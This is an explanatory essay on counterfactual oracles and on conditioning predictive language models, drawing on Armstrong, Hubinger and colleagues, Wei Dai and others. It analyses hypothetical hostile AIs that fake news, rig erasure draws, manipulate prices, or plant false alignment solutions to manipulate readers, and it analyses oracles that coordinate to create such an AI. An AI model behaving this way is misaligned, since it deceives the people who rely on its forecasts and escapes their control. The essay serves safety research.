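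Armstrong accepted this and added a correction to his post, saying that oracles capable of making such deals with one another could produce a hostile AI directly. He added that whether they would depends on how they make decisions, their incentives and the precautions people take. Armstrong and O'Rourke had already given a similar warning about oracles that give very short answers. They said that two five-bit answers that are safe separately might be dangerous together, and advised settling the first oracle's reward before running the second.

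Another commenter described how two oracles might create a hostile AI without making any deal. One predicts share prices and the other predicts crop yields, and each simulates a world in which nobody receives its answer. Suppose both forecasts happen to encode the same hostile program. In the world that the share-price oracle simulates, people read the crop forecast and end up running the program, which then manipulates share prices until they spell out its code, making the share-price forecast correct. The crop forecast is correct in the same way, since people in the crop oracle's simulated world read the share-price forecast and run the program.

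This shows that a pair of accurate forecasts could bring about an AI that would otherwise never have existed, but not that oracles would be likely to give such a pair. Unremarkable forecasts of prices and yields would be just as consistent with each other, much as several different answers would come true in Heitzig's startup example. Oracles trained on past prices and harvests would probably give the unremarkable forecasts, since no hostile program has ever controlled either.

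## The case for choosing which world to predict

A forecast is unlikely to carry a hostile AI's text if the world it describes has no hostile AI in it. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues therefore propose choosing carefully which world a large language model predicts. Such models learn to predict text from very large collections of it. They would have the model predict what people would write after long and difficult research in a world without powerful AI, rather than what an AI would write. They think this is the safest known way to get human-level and slightly superhuman work out of language models.

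### Inferring a world from observations

Hubinger and colleagues start with a diamond in a vault, an example from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and others. A model has learned to predict what the vault's security camera will record. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera that shows it still in place, the recording looks the same as if nothing had happened. An accurate model predicts that recording in both cases. The model may contain information that a thief is coming, but its users can't tell this from the prediction. Christiano and his coauthors looked for ways to extract such information, while Hubinger and colleagues ask what people can safely do with a predictor if nobody finds a way to do this.

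To predict a camera's recordings well, a model has to keep track of things the camera doesn't show, such as the thief, because these hidden states can affect what the camera records later. The model infers which hidden states probably produced its observations, then predicts what those states will lead to. It can also infer earlier states from later observations. For example, if somebody digs up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure is almost certainly in the ground today.

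A language model's "camera" is the whole process that turns events into training text. People write web pages, software copies them, and developers filter the copies. A prompt works as an observation that a certain text came through this process. The model infers what kind of world would produce that text and predicts how the text continues.

The world a model infers from a prompt may not be the one the user had in mind. If a prompt reports that Hubinger has left the San Francisco Bay Area, a model that knows little about him might infer that he has gone home to his family, but one that knows he grew up in the Bay Area might infer an earthquake.

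This describes how a good predictor should behave, not necessarily how it works inside. In a comment on the forum version by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, a team member wrote that they didn't expect models to literally carry out this kind of inference.

For safety, the most important consequence is that users can condition the model only on observations, not on facts. They can't specify that no hostile AI exists. They can only supply observations such as news reports that every AI laboratory has closed, and a hostile AI could have planted those reports. Hubinger and colleagues call such a condition an observation conditional. More reports can make it less likely that anyone will build a hostile AI later, but they can't rule out one that is already faking the news.

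### Why the predicted author should be human

In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same shift in other kinds of work, so that a predictor asked for outstanding research will increasingly attribute it to an AI.

They saw a hint of this in GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model from 2022. It wrote a short article on the future of AI and ended by saying that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author's name at the top of the article instead, the model named somebody called Sophia. The model may have judged from its own prose that the author was an AI, but it may also have learned that only AI authors identify themselves that way at the end of an article. OpenAI had also trained the model further after it learned to predict text, which could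 have taught it to identify itself as an AI.

An AI author is dangerous if it is hostile. Suppose users condition the model on somebody publishing a full solution to the AI alignment problem (how to make AI systems do what people intend) a year from now. People are very unlikely to manage that, so the model's prediction must also account for other unlikely explanations. One is that a hostile AI publishes a false solution to manipulate anyone who reads a prediction of it. Hubinger and colleagues accept that many hostile AIs wouldn't do this, but think the danger arises as long as some would and the model's predictions take this into account.

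This can matter even if the model isn't superintelligent and has never read anything written by a hostile AI. Hubinger and colleagues compare the model to a human researcher who tries as hard as possible to do what a malign superintelligence would do. Nobody should take that researcher's advice. The comparison is fair, but it also suggests that the danger depends on the model's ability, since other people have a reasonable chance of catching an impostor with only human abilities.

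Forecasts of the future are dangerous to read if hostile AI is likely to arise, which is also when people badly need help. If hostile AI is unlikely, the forecasts are fairly safe, but people have less need of them. Asking what will happen therefore does little to reduce the overall risk, which is why Hubinger and colleagues want to change which world is predicted.

They consider accepting hostile text and making it harmless, for example by allowing only proofs that a computer can check. But hardly anything people want from a powerful AI is a proof of that kind, and a person who looks at the proof might still be vulnerable. They then assume, for working purposes, that reading a prediction of what a malign superintelligence would write is always fatal. This is surely too strong, because a poor imitation, or a text meant for somebody else, may do nothing to its reader. But it is sensible for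 comparing precautions, and it explains why almost all of their precautions try to keep AI out of the forecast instead of inspecting the output.

### A future world or a different present

A user could ask the oracle to predict what the Alignment Forum will contain in 2050. Researchers will know far more by then, so the forecast could save decades of work. But hostile AI could also appear in that time. The later the date, the less remarkable a text has to be for an AI to be its most likely author.

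A user can instead ask about a present that differs from ours. For example, they might supply an article, dated this week, that announces a full solution to the alignment problem. The model no longer has to predict what AI systems will do over the next twenty-five years, but it does have to account for such an early announcement. One explanation is that a hostile AI already exists and has fooled everybody.

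A more ordinary explanation is that the article is fiction. The title "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" could introduce an April Fools' joke as well as a serious prompt. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a joke wouldn't produce, such as the same textbook still being online on other days, detailed technical reviews, and endorsements cryptographically signed by researchers. These should work well for ruling out a joke, but an AI capable of inventing the textbook could probably invent the reviews too.

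The model might also predict a harmless difference, such as alignment research having started earlier and got further in this other present. That would limit how strange the predictions could become. Developers could encourage it by removing from the training data whatever makes a solution look implausible, though the model might then learn to predict their filtering. Hubinger and colleagues don't favor either future worlds or altered present ones.

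A counterfactual oracle always predicts the future, with the dangers that brings. But Wei Dai's forum question avoids one problem with requesting a full solution. It asks only for the year's most popular posts, however good or bad they are, so the oracle doesn't have to predict a breakthrough and some strange cause for it.

### Conditions that make AI less likely

The simplest way to keep new AI systems out of a forecast is to predict only the near future. But this limits how much sequential research the predicted people can do. It also backfires if the user still wants something impressive, because a full solution to alignment within a month is even less plausible as human work than one within a year.

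A user who wants a longer period can condition on an event that delays AI development. Hubinger and colleagues mention a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a steep rise in the price of computing, and a catastrophic solar flare. Their most extreme example is a nuclear war that sets civilization back but leaves enough safety researchers alive to keep working for many years while nobody can build an AI. Conditioning on such a war doesn't require wanting one. The survivors may have no use for their results, but people in our world could read the predicted papers and apply them.

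Survivors of a nuclear war would presumably do less research than well-funded teams do now, and would have no new AI systems to experiment on. Users might also think a war quite possible, while the model has learned enough about international politics to assign it a very low probability. The model may then rate it more likely that an AI faked the reports of war.

The model will give some probability to a hostile AI existing already, if only because it doesn't know what every laboratory is doing. Such an AI could fake almost any observation, so conditioning on a later disaster can't reduce the risk of predicting a world with a hostile AI below this starting probability. If a condition is less probable than the AI's existence, the model will mostly predict worlds in which the AI has arranged it. Each extra requirement, such as a breakthrough by the survivors as well as a war, makes the condition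 less probable and so reduces the margin between the two probabilities.

Simulations also pose a risk that conditions can't remove. A model that allows for many possible sources of its data may treat it as possible that somebody is simulating that data to influence its predictions. No condition rules this out, because anything a user describes could also happen in a simulation. Hubinger and colleagues think the remedy is a model that always treats its real, physical camera as the only possible source of its data. They doubt that anyone could be confident of having such a model without tools for examining its internal workings.

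### Predicting the past

A hostile AI was less likely to exist some years ago than it is now. Developers could therefore train a model only on older text and have it predict no further than the present. The model would be much less useful, because it would have no recent data and could not predict the future.

Developers could keep a model's recent training data and ask it about a different past. But if the data runs to 2022, it shows that there was no nuclear war in 2020. A prompt reporting one might be interpreted as fiction, or as a sign that an AI has tampered with the historical record. If the model has information about its own existence, it could also predict only histories that lead to somebody building it. This would bring back the kind of AI that the different past was meant to rule out.

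### Keeping AI but making it trustworthy

Some conditions are meant to exclude only hostile AI. A user might condition on all the major laboratories adopting a method that people have good reason to trust, such as whole brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer). The model could then attribute brilliant work to an AI that isn't hostile.

This approach requires somebody to know which methods deserve trust, and anyone who knew that could use the method directly. Prediction still has an advantage, because a user can assume more testing and more cooperation between laboratories than anyone could arrange in reality. But if the model assigns almost no probability to the method working, reports of its success will only lead it to predict a world where somebody is mistaken or lying. Hubinger and colleagues see the idea mainly as a backstop, in case the predicted world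 contains an AI despite the other conditions.

Another approach is to leave AI in the world but keep its writing out of the data the model sees. If developers removed every AI-written text from the training data, a model might learn that it never sees such texts, however many exist. A single text that slipped through would contradict this pattern, and nobody knows how to make sure that a model learns it. A hostile AI could also persuade people to write what it wants, and its ideas might get into Wei Dai's private research forum that way.

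### Smaller requests

Users might also divide a problem into parts and run many predictions in parallel, each covering only a short period, which together might produce a lot of research. But if each run independently has a 1% chance of predicting a hostile AI, a hundred runs have about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. The extra runs add less risk if the model's information already establishes whether such AIs exist in the worlds it is predicting, because then either all the runs are affected or none are.

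Hubinger and colleagues advise against using the output of one run as the input to the next, because a year's research that appears overnight is much stranger than research done at the usual pace. Wei Dai's scheme for getting through twelve years of forum posts in one year does something similar, but his oracle wouldn't have to explain papers that appeared suddenly. People really would have read the earlier posts, and the oracle could correctly infer that an earlier forecast had supplied them. Hubinger and colleagues consider even this correct inference dangerous, because the model may not think the predictor most likely to have written such posts is safe.

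A user could ask the model itself what to condition on. This is somewhat circular, because the user needs a reason to trust that answer too. But it is a better first question than how to solve alignment, because human researchers are more likely to make progress on it. The predicted researchers might still report that no safe condition exists, after a careful laboratory has used up its lead over its rivals building the predictor.

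The last suggestion is to ask the model for less. A laboratory could list its conditions from most to least probable, measure how much the model's work improves at each step down the list, and stop when the improvement stops, because going further would only add danger. But the method can't safely produce work that no group of people could do. Hubinger and colleagues guess that the most it might produce safely is what a highly capable group could do in about five years under perfect conditions. They hope this will be enough to help align the next generation of models, for which the method would no longer work.

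This is the most convincing of their proposals because it doesn't depend on a model correctly interpreting an elaborate scenario. It also requires the most restraint from people who could get more out of the same model by being less careful.

### What erasure leaves in place

Hubinger and colleagues discuss erasure as a remedy for self-fulfilling forecasts. People rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so if a user conditions on people ignoring the forecast, the model might infer that something has gone badly wrong, perhaps that a hostile AI has already taken over. If people have promised in advance to let a random draw decide whether anyone reads the answer, the draw is an innocent explanation for why nobody did.

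But erasure removes the influence of only one answer and leaves every other AI system in place. Other predictors can restore some of that influence. Rubi and Johannes imagine that OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which people read the other's forecast, so, as with the share-price and crop oracles, the two can settle only on forecasts that come true because people read them. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the predicted world should contain no powerful AI systems, whether hostile or not. They are generally pessimistic about relying on an ignored answer.

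They also worry that the model won't believe the draw was random. The argument that erasure carries no information about the past assumes a fair draw, and a hidden AI might have rigged it. Let $a$ be the model's probability that such an AI exists and would always force an erasure, and let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of erasure in a fair draw. Then

$$P(\text{rigged} \mid E) = \frac{a}{a + (1-a)\,\varepsilon}.$$

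Suppose $a$ is one in ten thousand. If a fair draw hides one answer in a hundred, then after an erasure the model should be only about 1% confident that somebody rigged the draw. If a fair draw hides one in a million, it should be about 99% confident. These numbers are illustrative, but they are a reason not to make erasures extremely rare. The rate doesn't change the best answer for an oracle that only maximises its score, but it could matter a great deal for one that infers causes from what it observes.

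### A condition that sometimes comes true

Erasure is a much better condition for a prediction than nuclear war because operators can make it happen. If they ask a thousand questions and hide one answer in a hundred, they will eventually have about ten answers to compare with what really happened. They can use those comparisons in training to correct an oracle that has been predicting the wrong world. They can't make such comparisons when the oracle predicts research papers by survivors of a nuclear war.

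Rubi and Johannes argue that if only one oracle is missing from the predicted world, people there will want a replacement, and may build one and ask it the same question. The condition therefore has to make oracles impossible. But no question will ever be resolved in such a world, so there is nothing to train on. Training might even favour an easily predicted version of that world over an accurate one, because nobody could tell the difference.

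It is also hard to say what such a condition excludes. Plenty of ordinary software makes forecasts, and people can start an asset bubble without any software. A world with none of this would be so unlike ours that advice from it might not apply here. Rubi and Johannes think that a world without AI might still produce useful alignment research, but not good policies for delaying AI development.

One suggested compromise is for the oracle to predict what would happen if people read a forecast from a simple system with fixed probabilities instead of the oracle's. Operators could probably stage this on randomly chosen occasions and score the results, much as they score erasures. People would be less desperate for a substitute, but every other AI system would still exist.

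Users therefore have to choose between forecasts they can check about a world full of AI and uncheckable forecasts about a world with less of it. Combining the two helps only a little. An oracle with a good record on erased answers has shown that it can predict ordinary events, but not that it will interpret an imaginary solar flare as its users intend. Users could test it on smaller real events, such as an earthquake that stops chip production for a month, but success would be weak evidence about how well it would predict a collapse lasting ten years.

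### Whether language models forecast the future at all

A model trained only on past text may not forecast the future when asked to. Given a forum post dated 2050, it might treat the post as recent writing with a false date. Its continuation would then be present-day fiction about 2050, which would be safer to read than a real forecast but much less useful.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that the models of 2022 mostly did this. GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" for the actual present, even when they told it to write from a future date. They also asked one version of the model whether newspaper excerpts were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted when the same articles had earlier dates.

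The pattern wasn't consistent, however. The model might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It accepted a report of Democratic success in the midterm elections when the report was dated to a year without midterms, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues concluded only weakly that GPT-3.5 treated text about the future as fiction. They had also removed an example in which a future date seemed to improve the model's answer, because further tests left them unsure the effect was real. These were informal tests of a model now several generations old, so they are a reason to test newer models but provide little evidence about them.

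Hubinger and colleagues mention early work in which models similar to GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, were clearly worse at predicting world events than the combined judgment of human experts. Even a model that beat those experts when asked for probabilities might write fiction when given the opening of a forum post dated 2030.

They suggest two ways of training models to make real forecasts. Developers could present the training data in date order, so that the model always predicts text written later than anything it has trained on. Or they could label every document with its true date and web address, so that users could ask for a page from a particular site on a future day. The labels would have to be accurate throughout training, or the model could learn that some dates are false.

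A counterfactual oracle that learns from its own erasures has less of this problem, because each scored answer is about an event that had not yet happened when the oracle answered. But while operators can check one-week forecasts within a month, a ten-year forecast takes ten years to score. Until then, they have to hope that what the oracle learned from short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

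### Whether current models are still predictors

The approach also assumes that the model is a predictor, but developers keep training language models after they can predict text. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's outputs, and further training makes the model produce more of the kind they prefer. Hubinger and colleagues consider it plausible but uncertain that this training only selects a condition, so that the model still predicts text, but now the text of a helpful author. The training might instead turn the model into an agent with a goal of its own, and then no choice of condition would make it safe.

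There is a mathematical reason to think that the first outcome is possible. Developers often penalise a model for moving too far from the original predictor. Write $\pi_0(x)$ for the probability that the original predictor gives to a text $x$, $r(x)$ for the reward that the text earns, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The ideal result of the training is then

$$\pi(x) \propto \pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}.$$

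This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. The original predictor supplies the starting probabilities, and the reward serves as the evidence. A weaker penalty gives the reward more weight. However, the formula describes only the ideal distribution over texts, and a real model could approximate that distribution in many ways, including by becoming an agent.

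Even if training only selects a condition, people can't easily tell which one. Rewarding helpful answers might produce predictions of a very helpful AI or of an AI pretending to be helpful, since both would earn the same rewards.

More recent work gives the predictor view some support. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that language models learn to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, someone talking to an AI assistant is dealing with something like a character in a story the model is writing. The paper draws on evidence from models' behaviour, how training generalises, and studies of models' internal workings.

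If they are right, the main warning from Hubinger and colleagues applies to everyday products. The Assistant is an AI character, so a model that plays it is predicting an AI rather than a human. Hubinger and colleagues advised against training models to predict AIs, though they recognised that a truthful assistant has to say it is an AI. The danger depends on what kind of AI the model predicts the Assistant to be.

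Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, is confident that this account explains an important part of how current assistants behave, but it has two doubts. Later training may also give models goals beyond producing plausible text. And because models learn to play characters in the first stage of training, longer and more intensive later training might make them less like characters. In that case, even a carefully chosen condition would have less control over what a model writes.

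## How people behave when the answer is missing

The case for reading these forecasts depends on people carrying on much as before when the draw hides an answer. But they know they have lost the answer, and they may badly want it back. Whatever they do next is part of the world the oracle forecasts, so it affects every answer anyone reads.

### Asking again

The obvious thing to do after losing an answer is to put the same question to another oracle. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. Let $E_1$ be the erasure of the first oracle's answer and $E_2$ the erasure of the second's. Users want to know $\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2)$, the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But if the first oracle expects them to ask again, it reports

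$$\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1) = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, \text{not } E_2) + \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}(F \mid E_1, E_2),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the chance that an independent draw hides the second answer. If $\varepsilon$ is 1%, people read the second oracle's answer in 99% of the worlds that the first oracle is forecasting.

The fictional company that makes 6 if nobody sees a forecast, and 7.8 if the public sees a forecast of 6, shows how much this matters. Suppose people may ask one more time. The second oracle knows that there won't be a third, so it answers 6. The public nearly always reads that 6, so the first oracle answers about 7.8. If people may ask twice more, the first oracle answers about 8.9. If they may ask as often as they like, every oracle is in the same position and gives the same answer $x$, where

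$$x = 0.99\,(4.2 + 0.6x) + 0.01x.$$

The solution is 10.5, which is exactly what an ordinary oracle would answer. Unlimited re-asking therefore cancels the effect of erasure completely.

For this company that does little harm, since 10.5 is also the profit that investors will actually see. It's worse for Heitzig's startup founder, because forecasts of 10% and 90% would both come true and erasure no longer determines which one she gets. A fixed limit on re-asking can still determine the forecast. If a founder will succeed unless somebody tells her she'll fail, the last oracle forecasts success, and so do all the earlier ones. But users could get much the same benefit by making erasure rarer. Asking once with a one in ten thousand risk of erasure leaves them without an answer as often as asking up to twice with a 1% risk each time.

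A ban on re-asking is also hard to enforce. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and to ask again in other words or in parts when an answer is lost. For example, someone who loses a forecast of a company's profit can ask for its revenue and its costs. If the same model answers, they can probably work out the hidden forecast from its replies without ever seeing it. Training then compares the hidden forecast with a world that has already reacted to its contents. This pushes the model back towards forecasts that come true because people read them.

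### Several teams with separate draws

Even if a team never asks twice, it can't stop other teams from asking their own oracles. Suppose two banks each train an oracle to forecast the same company's profit, and each bank separately decides at random whether to hide its forecast. When one bank's forecast is hidden, the public can usually still see the other's, so each oracle learns from a market that has just reacted to the other oracle's forecast.

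If both oracles start at 6 and take turns learning, their forecasts rise to about 7.8, then 8.8, then 9.5, and settle near 10.4 (calculated from the company formula with a 1% erasure rate). That is close to the 10.5 an ordinary oracle would give, even though neither oracle is trying to manipulate anyone and each trains only on episodes in which its own answer stayed hidden.

The banks could avoid this by sharing a single draw, so that both forecasts disappear together and both oracles learn to answer 6. Two banks could easily arrange this. In a whole market, every firm with a useful forecasting system would have to join, including firms that would profit from having the only forecast on a day when everyone else lost theirs. Armstrong considered having each oracle assume that every other oracle's answers were erased over the same period, but noted that somebody would first have to define which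 oracles those are.

### Hiding every answer at once

A commenter on Armstrong's post about the oracle paper suggested letting people ask again, but having the oracle assume that nobody will read its later answers either. Someone replied that the oracle would then be forecasting a very improbable world, in which the user would probably act very frustrated, and that it seemed better to reduce re-asking than to allow it.

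With a 1% erasure rate, three independent draws in a row will all hide the answer one time in a million. That rarity doesn't change the best answer for an oracle that maximises its score. Every forecast still describes the world in which the answer was hidden, though almost nobody who reads the forecast lives in that world.

Although answers are erased at random, people choose whether to ask again. Someone who asks a third time has already lost two answers and still thinks the question is urgent. By then they may be relying on a system they would normally distrust, or acting on a guess because they can't wait any longer. An oracle that forecasts what they do next is describing the behaviour of desperate people to readers who have no reason to be desperate.

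Much of this is avoidable. Armstrong and O'Rourke let several questions share one erasure event, and the same method could work for repeated questions. If one draw applies to a question until its scoring date, asking again after an erasure can't produce an answer, so the chance of going without one stays at 1% and people have less reason to keep trying. The software would have to recognise the same question in different words, which is difficult but probably easier than forecasting how someone behaves after three failures.

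Even with a single draw, hiding more answers leaves people with more work. This was a problem for Evan Hubinger's scheme in the *Contest* thread, in which a person answers a question with the oracle's help on smaller ones. To remove any incentive to manipulate that person, Hubinger suggested rewarding the oracle only if the draw also hid the answers to all the smaller questions. Wei Dai objected that people would then have to work through the whole tree of questions by hand. If each question leads to ten more, three levels contain 1,110 smaller questions. People would run out of resources, and an honest forecast of their answer would be useless.

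Hubinger also suggested approximating his rule, for example by making erasure more likely with each further question. Wei Dai replied that this made little sense if a complete erasure would only exhaust everybody. He preferred to have people think normally for a while and write down their thoughts, as in his forum proposal. That seems better, because after an erasure people would be doing something they already know how to do.

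Another commenter on Rubi and Johannes's post proposed a more extreme assumption: oracles would forecast a world where, as if by a law of nature, nobody can ever read an oracle's prediction. People there would have no reason to build a replacement, since they couldn't read its answers either. But operators could never score such a forecast, just as they could never score one about a world without oracles.

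### Projects that depend on oracles

Armstrong (2013) warned in *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* that people might become dependent on an oracle. Dependence creates a further problem with a counterfactual oracle, because the oracle forecasts how people cope without its answers, and they cope worse the more they rely on them.

cousin_it applied this to AI safety in the *Contest* thread. If the project that is supposed to prevent a hostile AI depends on oracles, a hostile AI is more likely in a world where the oracles are silent. That is also the world from which the predictions come.

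Suppose, for illustration, that a safety team has a 2% chance of failing to stop a hostile AI this year with its oracles and a 10% chance without them. The team faces a 2% risk but reads forecasts from a world where the risk is 10%. If it hands still more of its work to the oracles, its own risk might fall to 1% while the risk in the forecast world rises to 15%. The team would then feel safer even though the forecasts it reads had become more dangerous.

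How much this matters depends on how many answers disappear. A team that loses one forecast in a hundred loses very little, and the world around it stays fairly normal and full of other oracles' forecasts. cousin_it was describing a world in which all the oracles are silent, which is much closer to what happens when one draw hides every answer. Using one draw for everything is the remedy for re-asking and for uncoordinated teams, but it makes dependence more dangerous, because people lose all the oracles' help at once and may have forgotten how to manage without it.

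### A drought without a warning

An honest forecast of an emergency can also mislead people when no AI has interfered with anything. In an invented example, a water ministry asks an oracle every January to predict the report that the ministry will publish in December about how it managed the year. This year the rain will stop on 1 April for 180 days. The reservoirs will then hold enough water for 150 days of normal use.

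Suppose the draw hides the answer. The ministry carries on as usual until early July, when it finds it has 60 days of water left and 90 days to wait for rain, so it has to cut consumption by a third. Farms use a third of the water, so the ministry shuts off all irrigation, and the harvest fails. It also puts an AI system in charge of the pipes without having time to test it. The system works, the taps keep running, and the December report praises both decisions.

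If the draw doesn't hide the answer, the ministry reads that report in January. Its information about rainfall still fully applies, because nothing the ministry does affects the weather. The figure of 60 days' water in July doesn't apply, because it assumes normal consumption until then. With the warning, the ministry can start saving on 1 April and need only cut consumption by a sixth.

The praise for shutting off irrigation in July doesn't apply in April either. The decision made sense in July because the only alternative was dry taps. Nobody writing the report would have compared it with a small cut in April, because by July it was too late for that. If the minister reads the report as advice and shuts off irrigation in April, farmers lose a harvest that the warning could have saved.

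Suppose the untested AI system has an 80% chance of working. The most likely December report then praises it, so an oracle scored on how closely its text resembles the real report would tend to write praise. Someone reading that forecast in January would see a success but not the 20% chance of disaster. They would still have plenty of time to test the system, but the forecast would make testing look unnecessary.

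A careful reader would avoid most of these mistakes, since the report gives dates and reservoir levels. The danger is greater when the answer is a recommendation, such as "shut off irrigation", with nothing to show why people resorted to it. The ministry would do better to ask about rainfall and work out the measures itself.

One commenter on *Problems with Counterfactual Oracles* made much the same objection as Heitzig, warning that a prediction can be arbitrarily wrong for the people who read it. Another hoped that the effects would stay small because the oracle doesn't search for self-confirming forecasts. In the drought example, the forecast is exactly right about the rain but badly misleading about what to do. This error comes from the ministry's own behaviour, so it occurs even without any manipulation by the oracle.

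### Planning for an erasure

People can decide in advance what they'll do if the draw hides an answer. Armstrong's sample entry for his contest asks for Google's share price in a month's time. In it, the programmers promise that if nobody sees the answer, they won't put the question to any oracle for a month.

Sometimes people also have to promise to act if the answer is erased. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if, after an erasure, somebody tests the treatment and gives the result to the scoring system. In an emergency, doctors might skip the trial and give the treatment to everyone. Nobody would then know how well it worked, and the oracle would have nothing reliable to learn from.

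A plan can also improve the question the oracle is asked. The water ministry could promise to follow its normal drought manual after an erasure, and have experts write in December what it should have done since January. The oracle would then predict the experts' advice instead of the ministry's emergency decisions. Looking back, the experts would probably recommend the small cut in April, which is what a reader in January needs to know.

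The oracle forecasts what people will do, whatever they have promised. If officials would break their promise in one drought out of three, an accurate forecast has to allow for that. They are most likely to break it over the most important questions, because those are the ones they most want answered. Real erasures give operators some evidence about whether people keep their promises, but a team that keeps its promise after losing a share price forecast may break it after losing a warning of war.

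A different approach is to keep people from knowing that an erasure has happened. One entry in *Contest* proposes an oracle that chooses both a message and the time to deliver it. After an erasure, nothing arrives, and people learn why only at the end of the episode. They then enter the message $m^*$ they wish they had received and the time $t^*$ when they wish it had arrived. If the oracle chose $m^*$, its reward is $-(t^* - t_o)^2$, where $t_o$ is the delivery time it chose. Any other message brings an infinite penalty.

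Until the delivery time, people behave the same whether or not the draw has hidden the message, because they can't tell the difference. This suits an alarm particularly well. A research team could ask for a warning when continuing would produce dangerous results, and keep everything useful it learned before then. But this works only if silence is normal. A ministry that expects a report every January will notice when none arrives. A team that trusts the alarm may also take risks it would otherwise avoid, which would make the world where the warning is erased more dangerous.

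### Insurance and suspension

Another participant in the *Contest* thread suggested buying insurance against erasure. Erasures are rare, so the insurance would be cheap. At a 1% erasure rate, a fair premium of £1 buys £100 of cover. People who lost an answer would then have money to deal with the consequences and less reason to do something reckless.

The participant mainly wanted people in the erased world to have enough power to prevent disasters, including dangerous physics experiments anywhere in the world. If insurance wasn't enough, erasure could depend on a random string of text turning out to be a usable proof that P = NP. People in the erased world could then solve a huge range of hard computing problems and would always have as much power as they needed. The participant conceded that this might be too much, because even the oracle could have trouble predicting such a world.

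Insurance makes the erased world less desperate, but its main drawback is that it also makes that world less like the reader's. If the water ministry receives £500 million after losing its warning, it may spend it on tankers and desalination plants. The ministry that reads about them in January has no payout and can't afford to copy them. A modest payout that only replaces what the answer was worth would cause less distortion than one that makes people powerful.

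Insurance also works badly with a shared draw. Insurers can offer cheap cover because only a few customers usually claim at once. If one draw hides every forecast in the country, all the customers claim on the same day, and the insurer may be unable to pay. Money also can't make up for some losses. A safety team that has lost a year of research can hire more people, but they can't redo the work immediately.

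cousin_it combined insurance with a rule for stopping. If the draw hides a forecast that looks $N$ days ahead, people stop using oracles for $N$ days and use the insurance money to compensate their clients. As long as no erasure happens, they can ask as often as they like. This prevents a message chain, because nobody questions another oracle while an erased answer is waiting for its score. cousin_it considered it a big improvement, but it doesn't stop a hostile AI from arising without an oracle's help and getting into the forecast directly.

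Suspending oracle use is much more disruptive for long forecasts than for short ones. Suppose a team asks one question a day, and each answer has a 1% chance of being erased. If its forecasts look a week ahead, the team is without oracles about 7% of the time. If they look a year ahead, that rises to about 78%. Making erasure a hundred times rarer lowers the year-ahead figure to about 4%, but then the team gets only one scored answer every 28 years, which is useless for training.

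Under the rule, a long forecast also describes a harder world, because the team there has no oracles for a year. But a team that regularly works without oracles, say for a week every few months, is less likely to forget how, and will probably cope much better with an erasure than a team that has never gone without them.

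## How likely it is that an AI wrote the forecast text

Even if a team copes well with an erasure, an AI system could still write the text that the oracle forecasts. One participant in *Contest* wanted people to write a message to their past selves after an erasure, and wanted the oracle to give a probability for every message they might write. Reading one message, drawn at random according to those probabilities, carries the same risk of disaster as living through the period. If a hostile AI takes over in 3% of the possible months ahead, it writes 3% of the messages. The reader also has to live through the month, so the total risk is about 6%.

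This rule works as long as people accept whatever message comes, but it fails when they ask for an excellent one, because a message's excellence is evidence about whether an AI wrote it.

### From 2% to 67%

Let $A$ mean that an AI wrote the text, and let $Q$ mean that the text is as good as the question demands. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(A \mid Q) = \frac{P(A)\,P(Q \mid A)}{P(A)\,P(Q \mid A) + P(\text{not } A)\,P(Q \mid \text{not } A)}.$$

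Take some invented figures. AI systems write 2% of the texts in the world that the oracle predicts. One AI text in ten is good enough, but only one human text in a thousand. Then

$$P(A \mid Q) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.1}{0.02 \times 0.1 + 0.98 \times 0.001} \approx 0.67.$$

If AI systems and humans reach the standard equally often, the chance that an AI wrote the text stays at 2%, however high the standard is. The chance rises with how many times more often AI systems reach the standard, which is 100 here. Humans write 49 texts for every AI text, so an AI becomes the more likely author once that ratio passes 49. At a ratio of 10, the chance is about 17%. Raising the standard therefore makes an AI author more likely if AI systems have a bigger advantage at harder tasks.

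Hubinger and colleagues expect the starting chance to rise as AI systems write more of the web. The share of web pages that AI systems write isn't a reliable estimate of the starting chance for a particular site, because it could be far too high for a private forum of thirty researchers or far too low for a site full of software agents. Anyone who wants a realistic starting chance also has to decide who counts as the author when a researcher edits an AI's draft.

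Wei Dai's question is about the year's twenty most popular forum posts, so votes select the posts, even though the question sets no standard of quality. Suppose a forum has 1,000 posts a year, 20 of them by AI systems. If authorship makes no difference to popularity, AI systems write an average of 0.4 of the top twenty posts. If each AI post is 100 times as likely as a human post to reach the top twenty, they write about 13. Voters reward what persuades them, so AI systems could fill the list by being more persuasive without doing better research. The team could at least see this happening by comparing the lists from year to year, if authors were honest about who they were.

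A language model's own output may also lead it to predict an AI author. The model writes a long answer piece by piece and treats each finished piece as part of the text it is continuing. If its prose looks slightly artificial, it may become more confident that the author is an AI, but this evidence is spurious because the model wrote the prose itself. A model that starts with a 2% probability of an AI author, and finds each of its paragraphs 1.5 times as typical of an AI as of a human, reaches about 54% after ten paragraphs.

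Hubinger and colleagues think a model could end up predicting AI-written text, because recognising artificial text is probably easier than writing text that nobody can recognise. In the extreme case, the model predicts its own output, and then any continuation counts as accurate. They expect developers to fix that, because such a model would be useless for almost anything. A model that predicts another AI's output may still write well, so developers have less commercial reason to notice. Training on erased answers should discourage a counterfactual oracle from imitating an AI, because text in an AI's style will match human posts badly.

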